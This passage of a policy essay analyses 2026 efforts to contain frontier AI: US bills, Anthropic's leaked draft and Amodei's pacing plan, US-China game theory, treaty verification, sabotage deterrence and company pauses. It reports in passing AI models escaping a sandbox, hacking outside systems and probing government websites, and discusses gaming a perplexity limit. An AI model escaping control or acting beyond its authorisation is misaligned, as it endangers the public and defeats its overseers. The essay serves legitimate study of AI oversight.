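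Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Two months later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

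Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Another proposal, introduced in July after an OpenAI model hacked outside systems, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

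The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Like the DNA bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

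### The draft bill leaked in October

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. The draft includes most of the six steps, but its permission step is very weak.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

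The word "imminent" matters a lot here. If a model had a 10% chance of helping somebody kill a million people within five years, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths, but the developer's lawyers could argue that the danger was not imminent.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department could not block a model on its own authority. It would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

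The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and would prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. However, he considers its provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

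Evaluators could certify themselves without holding a licence or meeting any minimum standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, supports him. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI law could adopt all three changes cheaply, although few people have the skills to test frontier models and many of them have worked for the developers.

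Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. As Hashim notes, the Trump administration had already targeted the company, and officials who can block a model for safety can also block one to punish its maker. But a law could guard against this by letting the regulator block a model immediately, before any court ruling, and giving the developer a quick appeal.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the wording on state laws in the company's draft bill was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said the draft left out some things the company wants, partly because the ideas were too new to put into legal language (statement quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

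### Amodei's November plan

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), included some of those ideas in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

The outline goes much further than the leaked draft. Developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations licensed by them, would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would check that safety measures worked as described. The government could use a defined administrative process to block releases and internal training. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that obeyed it could still be liable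 for harm caused by its carelessness, according to passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better ones. Developers already do this in small ways, for example by having a model write code that filters data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. A developer that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones, and a regulator could lengthen the wait.

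Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of this but thinks it falls well short. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, modelled the waiting period assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In the median result, it delayed AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The group considers both figures very uncertain. The delay would be shorter if the rule covered only large jumps in ability, because a developer could release the same improvement in several small steps.

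Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would let the regulator avoid many arguments about whether a particular model is safe, which current risk assessment is often not good enough to settle. But it would restrict harmless research as well as dangerous research.

Sacks attacked the plan from the other direction, calling it "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control). He thinks small firms, unlike large laboratories, cannot absorb the fixed costs of testing and reporting. For example, a compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. He also thinks such rules would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

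Legislators can address much of this by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act largely would. But catching up keeps getting cheaper, so a firm too small for the law to cover will eventually be able to build what only a very large company could before. If the exemption depended only on size, the hundredth company to reach a dangerous capability would escape the strict rules that applied to the first. Applying the rules based on tested capability would close this gap, but it would require testing far more models.

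The left has its own worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The leaked draft partly supports him, since it would have limited the government's power over the company that wrote it. The November plan would add to that company's burdens, but a rule that slows every developer equally also protects whoever is ahead.

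### Why countries race

Even an excellent American law would not bind China. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower work, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

In a simple game-theory model of the difficulty, two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is country A's result and the second is country B's, and higher numbers are better.

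| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

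These numbers assume that the only thing to fear is the other side's victory. Suppose instead that both governments believe a race could end in a loss of control that would hurt both countries, whoever caused it. Let this expected loss be h, and subtract it from both results whenever at least one country races. If h is 2, the table becomes:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
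| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now A does better by restraining if B restrains (3 against 2), and still does better by racing if B races (0 against −1). This is a coordination problem. Neither side wants to break an agreement the other is keeping, but each has to believe the other will keep it.

It is possible to work out how strong that belief has to be. Let p be the chance that the other country restrains. On average, restraint gives

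3p + (1 − h)(1 − p),

and racing gives

(4 − h)p + (2 − h)(1 − p).

Restraint is better when p is greater than 1/h. Each government needs to be more than 50% sure that the other will show restraint if the expected loss is 2, and more than 25% sure if it is 4. If the loss is 1 or less, no amount of trust is enough and the prisoner's dilemma remains.

But both governments have to see the danger. If Washington puts the loss at 4 and Beijing puts it at 0.5, Beijing will race, and Washington, expecting this, will race too. Evidence of the danger could therefore restrain both sides as much as a formal limit would, if both accept it.

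This is the best argument for the AI Audit Authority that Suleyman and Bhaskar propose in *The Coming Wave*. The international body would find facts but not regulate or build anything. Its auditors would record the size of the leading models and check them for warning signs, such as the ability to improve themselves, set their own goals or acquire resources without human oversight. The United Nations created a panel of 40 scientists in 2025 to assess research on AI, but it works from published evidence and has no right to enter a laboratory.

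### Making cheating unprofitable

Where the prisoner's dilemma remains, an agreement has to change the results. Let G be what a country gains by cheating, q the chance that somebody catches it, and P the penalty if they do. Cheating stops paying when

q × P > G.

In the first table, a country that races while the other restrains gains 1. To deter this, the penalty has to be worth more than 4 if inspectors would catch the country 25% of the time, but only about 1.25 if they would catch it 80% of the time.

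Several weak detection methods can add up to a strong one. If three methods each have a 40% chance of exposing a violation and they fail independently, all three will miss it only about 22% of the time (0.6³). They may not fail independently, since a government that deceives inspectors is probably also watching its potential whistleblowers.

The same calculation applies to companies. A developer that thinks it has an even chance of getting away with a violation faces an expected fine of at most $500,000 in California, less than a leading company might earn from one extra day on the market. In Europe, the maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, so the expected fine could reach $300 million. Only the European fine is likely to influence when a company releases a model.

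Countries are harder to punish. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that did not join risked losing trade, and the obvious equivalent for AI is losing access to chips. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to take away. It could offer China access to chips under a treaty and withdraw that access after a violation, but it would have to relax export controls that Congress is about to tighten.

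Inspectors would also have to discover a violation while there was still time to respond, as nuclear inspectors try to do. A penalty imposed after two years would not deter anyone who expects to have an unbeatable lead after one.

### What inspectors would have to see

Inspectors would first need a list of the relevant data centres and some confidence that it was complete. Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100-class chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. Records of chip sales and location checks on the chips themselves would help inspectors find undeclared sites.

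Older capabilities are much easier to hide. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. To repeat GPT-4's training run in a year, a developer would therefore need

2 × 10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1,600

chips. They would draw a little over two megawatts, which many ordinary industrial buildings use. If better methods cut the necessary compute tenfold, 160 chips would be enough. A treaty could police the frontier for some time with satellites and sales records, but would gradually lose sight of any fixed capability.

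Inspectors would then have to check what the chips in a declared data centre were doing, without learning the developer's secrets. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out one method in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and hands over a sealed record of them. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training between one copy and the next on trusted machines, and compare the results. If the developer has falsified 1% of the intervals and the inspectors check 300, they will find at least one false interval with probability

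1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The record shows that the declared training took place, but the inspectors also have to account for the chips' remaining time, in case the developer was training something else. Running a model for customers can look a lot like running it to generate data for a new one.

Research ideas are the hardest thing to verify, because a better algorithm can fit in a few pages and may need only modest experiments. The closest thing to inspection would be access to staff, through protected whistleblowers, interviews and resident evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes. Companies might accept such evaluators from their own government. American and Chinese laboratories are much less likely to accept them from each other's countries, so the evaluators might have to come from neutral states or an international agency.

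### Treaty designs

Proposals differ in how much they would forbid. In one of the mildest, Trager and several colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits their oversight of airlines. Each government would license its own developers, and the organisation would check that it was doing so properly. Members would not import products containing AI from countries that failed certification, or sell those countries chips. The design gives outsiders a reason to join and does not require foreign inspectors to examine individual models. But it assumes that the largest countries would restrict trade with each other, which governments rarely like doing.

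In a memo that VandeHei and Allen describe, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Such a rule would address the danger directly, but the parties would need a measurement they all trusted.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published the strictest detailed draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Anyone who owned more than about 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The coalition would also ban some research into better algorithms, which would otherwise gradually allow more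 capable models to be trained within the limit. This draft has stronger measures against hidden progress than the others. It would also be the most demanding for governments, which would have to watch scientists closely and give up models better than those their citizens already use.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the single principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Almost any government could sign such a pact, because signing would not require it to stop anything it is now doing. The pact might still be a useful start, as the early ozone agreement was, if the signatories later added limits and checks.

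### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai.

The latest step came in September 2026, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents and for encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

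Amodei wants the United States to seek agreements with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He also argues that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks the United States should first pause AI research, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

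In the game's terms, Lifland's proposal is meant to raise China's estimate of p, the chance that its rival will restrain itself. The signal would be believable because Washington would have to make a sacrifice to send it. The proposal works only if Chinese leaders already think a race is dangerous enough for trust to matter. If they don't, a pause would give them time to catch up. Washington could reduce that risk by keeping the first pause short, but that would also weaken the signal.

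### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They expect that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. A country that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert hacking to spoil a training run, then attack the power supply or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb them. If every country knows this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence first.

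They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. They think it already describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance what would provoke them and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

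The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has objected that countries cannot observe each other's progress in AI well enough. Compute is only a rough guide, and a government that relied on spies might miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. Satellites can detect a nuclear missile launch within minutes, but an AI project has no comparable event to detect, since its models improve gradually and the most capable ones may never be released.

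Researchers at RAND have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and doubted that sabotage would be reliable. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while sabotage would target a country that has not attacked anybody. Sabotage might also gain only a few months, even if it destroyed billions of dollars of equipment, because a developer can keep copies of the weights in several places and spread its work over many data centres.

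A threat does not have to be certain to deter. If a sprint would be worth 4 to a country and sabotage has a 50% chance of making it lose 10, the country would lose on average by sprinting. But the threat has to be believable. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites when Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so each would have to believe that the other would risk a nuclear war to stop a training run.

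Security that protects a model's weights from thieves also keeps out foreign spies, so governments would know less about how far along a rival was and have more reason to assume the worst. Hendrycks and his co-authors want strong protection against terrorists and enough openness between great powers to keep them calm. It is hard to see how countries could have both without letting in each other's inspectors. Those inspections would require some of the treaty that sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

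## Will companies, scientists and the public hold back?

Treaties and sabotage are meant for developers who will stop only if forced to. Four of Suleyman's ten steps rely instead on people choosing to hold back. He wants critics to help build the technology, companies to serve a purpose beyond profit, professionals to admit their failures, and the public to demand controls.

Laws are a poor substitute for voluntary restraint by companies, scientists and the public. Regulators usually see a product after its makers have settled the design, so someone who cares about safety has to be involved earlier. A law can forbid a dangerous release, but it can't make directors give up the profit from an unwise release that is legal. Rules that require companies to report incidents are hard to enforce for near misses, because often only the people involved know about them. Legislators also rarely pass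 a costly law until voters want it.

Suleyman presents himself as a model of the critic who also builds technology, according to the review in Issues in Science and Technology. He thinks other critics put too much faith in op-eds and theoretical frameworks. But a critic who joins a company also gains colleagues, shares and a reason to release the product.

### Oversight inside companies

DeepMind's oversight arrangements lasted only as long as Google wanted them to. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics and safety board as a condition of the sale. The board reportedly met only once. The Wall Street Journal reported that the founders then spent years negotiating for independent trustees and some legal separation from Google, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Suleyman also set up a panel in 2016 to review DeepMind's work with British hospitals. Its members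 could question staff and publish what they found, but the panel closed after Google absorbed the health team.

OpenAI gave its overseers more power, allowing its non-profit board to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, but rehired him within the week after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) calls the episode "The Blip". The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not run an AI company without its staff.

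Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In 2023 the company created a trust whose members have no financial stake and can choose a majority of the board.

Anthropic now has many more shareholders to satisfy. It went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest such offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model, and the shares rose (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Reuters put the rise at about 8% in early trading, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish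 caution. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter.

### What companies held back in 2026

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some frontier training | Two weeks, as announced |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November |
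| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to hold it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company also paused because it had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later.

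In September OpenAI stopped again, this time because its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), but it alone decided when it was confident.

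OpenAI gave up a finished product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told Beaumont that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. Testing before release served its purpose here without any law, but it held back only one model, for about seven weeks, and did not stop work on the next.

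Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding back out of caution or because it is convenient. Siddiqui (2026) points out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in the week Altman discussed a joint pause with his staff, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

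Anthropic's delay raised similar doubts. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Staff moves are more convincing evidence. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company transferred more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and safety work.

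### How much time a pause buys

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks.

The group got this figure from its computer model of AI progress. Lifland explains that the group modeled a late pretraining run but let the rest of the company's research continue. Researchers can still improve their methods and train existing models further, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they learn in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly understates the delay.

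Anthropic's other measure may achieve more because the wait recurs with every new model, unlike a single late start. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of its research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

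Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

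Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about Amodei's offer to wait 14 days. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He assumes that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Even if research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

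All these estimates come from one group's model, which depends on an assumption about how much AI will speed up AI research, so the exact figures deserve little trust. The reasoning behind them is more reliable. Pausing one activity delays progress less than pausing all research, because people and chips move to other work.

### Would it help if one company stopped?

Amodei's answer is for Anthropic to lead by example. He expects other companies to copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. He admits that a company gains influence by leading the field but also speeds the whole field up. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards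 better safety and one towards superintelligence, and thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the delay, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He argues that stopping for good would be a bad bet if, for example, things had an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic building the most powerful systems and only a 60% chance with a rival building them.

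Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a different bet. One company would stop its frontier training, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. Add two assumptions to Dearnaley's numbers: a joint pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%, and a failed attempt would cost the company a little of its lead and lower the chance to 78%. If q is the chance that the others follow, the attempt is worthwhile when

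0.9q + 0.78(1 − q) > 0.8,

which means when q is above about 17%. If the company could never resume, the 78% would become 60%, and q would have to be above 67%.

Irving also points out that a company can design its own pause around its existing teams without first negotiating a definition. He doubts it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause on the condition that others do too, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. His own plan partly shares this problem, since the company that pauses must judge whether anyone has followed.

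### Employees and chief executives

AI researchers have leverage over their employers because they are hard to replace. In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew its contract. But other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* appealed to the government to get past this limit. By September, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They blamed competition for making each company and country reluctant to slow down alone.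 Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, now at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the tools without waiting for the government.

In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Altman told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer.

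By that night, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed, according to Parekh, who also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a supporter. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. The US and Chinese governments did not join, and President Trump called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested how companies might turn the call into something they could measure. Each would promise not to go beyond a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and

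perplexity = e^(average loss).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's record going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Companies rarely reveal such data, so this is a change in professional culture.

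Companies could also cheat a limit on pretraining perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If one token in 200 contained a Z and the model gave each such token a probability of one in a billion, its average loss would rise by about 0.1 and its perplexity by about 11%, though it would be nearly as useful. Pretraining perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Larsen and his co-authors think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down.

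### Suleyman's two roles

Suleyman wants society to be able to refuse AI, but his job is to build more capable versions of it. In 2023, when his start-up Inflection was planning training runs 10 to 100 times larger than GPT-4's, Wiblin asked him about this conflict. Suleyman answered that the danger came from the spread of power, not from the training run. He said that others would build such models without him and that taking part let him influence the rules. He promised to step back from AI that improves itself or acts autonomously, according to the highlights in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*.

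A reader replied that only four or five companies were then in the race, and that a chief executive who wanted to minimise the risk would at least try to coordinate a slowdown before calling it hopeless. This is a fair criticism, since every company in a race can excuse itself by saying that a coordinated slowdown is hopeless.

Suleyman has also become more worried. In 2023 he called talk of an "intelligence explosion" a distraction and thought rogue AI might become a real concern in eight to twelve years. Abhijith M B (2026) reports in *Really, really nervous* that by November 2026 Suleyman was "really, really nervous" about AI improving AI, but that Microsoft has not slowed down and is putting AI agents into Windows 11.

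When Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team in November 2025, he conceded that less safe systems might develop faster than safe ones. He proposed building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with firm limits on their autonomy. Such systems should be easier to control, but Microsoft would have to keep to those limits while competitors sold more general and independent systems.

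Two days after Amodei's call, Suleyman told Herrera that "now's the time for coordination". He meant telling responsible outsiders how capable a company's models are, a smaller commitment than slowing down. He would not say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. He also listed obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside companies, such as finding a neutral party and deciding what it would do. Anthropic started working with such evaluators within weeks.

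Suleyman's conflict of interest is more a reason to doubt his judgement about which restraints are practical than to reject his case for containment. He benefits from restraints that let Microsoft carry on, but he also predicted that money and competition would defeat restraint, and his own career fits that prediction. A fairer test would be whether he has kept his 2023 promise to step back from self-improving AI. Outsiders could apply that test if Microsoft disclosed how much of its AI research is now done by AI.

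### Public pressure

Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But people who tell pollsters they want caution may not change how they vote or which products they use.

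Campaigns aimed at companies have had little direct success. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company that July.

AI was a prominent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly while those favouring safety did well, and Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more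 likely.

The voters' complaints overlap only partly with the aims of containment. A town that blocks a data centre may slow AI a little, and a law on children's chatbots may reduce some harm, but neither restricts published model weights or orders for synthetic DNA. A movement for containment would have to persuade people who worry about their bills and jobs to support controls on dangers that few people have seen.

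Some campaigners think the public will take too long. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027 and wants a pause or a sharp slowdown within six to twelve months. He therefore recommends lobbying California and pressing companies to act without the federal government. He would turn to Washington only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

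### Who is "we"?

Mitcham and Fuchs object that "we" changes meaning throughout Suleyman's proposals. It can refer to him and his co-author, AI researchers, all scientists and engineers, the West or humanity. These groups have different powers, since engineers can redesign a model but only governments can sign a treaty. The reviewers also doubt that the European Union or the United States could lead a worldwide effort, and they wonder whether Suleyman suffers from the pessimism aversion he criticises in others.

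Suleyman agrees that no such "we" exists yet, and replies "let's build one". This is a reasonable goal, since every treaty and profession began with people who had not yet organised, but his reply doesn't include a method for reaching it. The chief executives formed a loose group of this kind in a single day in September, but it included only people who already agreed, and none of them had to give anything up to join.

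The objection to an "Apollo program" for AI safety is harder to answer. The moon landing had one government in charge, and its success did not depend on the Soviet space programme being safe. A safety technique that works perfectly at one company does not make other companies' models safer unless they adopt it too. Some of the work, such as protecting model weights against a particular kind of attacker, suits an engineering programme, but persuading every developer to use the results does not.

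### What restraint needs from law

Companies can voluntarily withhold a bad model, move staff to safety work and let outsiders assess them, and they can do so faster than a legislature can act. The outsiders' findings can matter. In November the evaluation group METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and Jurkovic treats it as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. Scientists can also decline to start a line of research, as with mirror life. But a developer that has working models and paying customers is unlikely to stop for long while its rivals continue.

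A promise by several companies is fragile even when all of them mean it. If five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise for a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

In practice one breach would probably lead to others. A binding rule could also cover companies that never promised anything.

Companies may need the government's consent to slow AI development together, as AI executives have suggested, because American antitrust law forbids many agreements among competitors to limit what they sell. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Congress could exempt agreements that meet defined safety conditions and require an independent body to check that companies aren't using them to raise prices or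 exclude newcomers.

Professional culture needs legal support too. American pilots report their own mistakes partly because regulators generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. California's AI law protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but a researcher elsewhere may still have to risk their career to speak up.

Governments can also impose a pause that no company would choose. In June, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. The twenty-day removal lasted nearly twice as long as OpenAI's own pause in September.

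## Would effective containment cost too much freedom?

In June 2026 the White House decided on its own to restrict Anthropic's best models. A society that wants to be able to refuse a technology has to give somebody that kind of power, and whoever holds it may abuse it.

Suleyman and Bhaskar expect some governments to go much further. Fear of engineered pandemics or automated wars could lead governments to watch everyone constantly to keep dangerous tools out of the wrong hands. The dilemma is between catastrophe, if powerful technologies spread freely, and dystopia, if governments do whatever it takes to stop the spread. Suleyman and Bhaskar call the way between the two the "narrow path", and think the chances of staying on it shrink as the technologies get cheaper.

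How much containment restricts freedom depends on whom a government has to watch. Checking orders at some 700 DNA suppliers, or finding large data centres from their power lines, would hardly affect most people's lives, but checking what more than a billion people ask their AI models would affect far more people.

### Bostrom's panopticon

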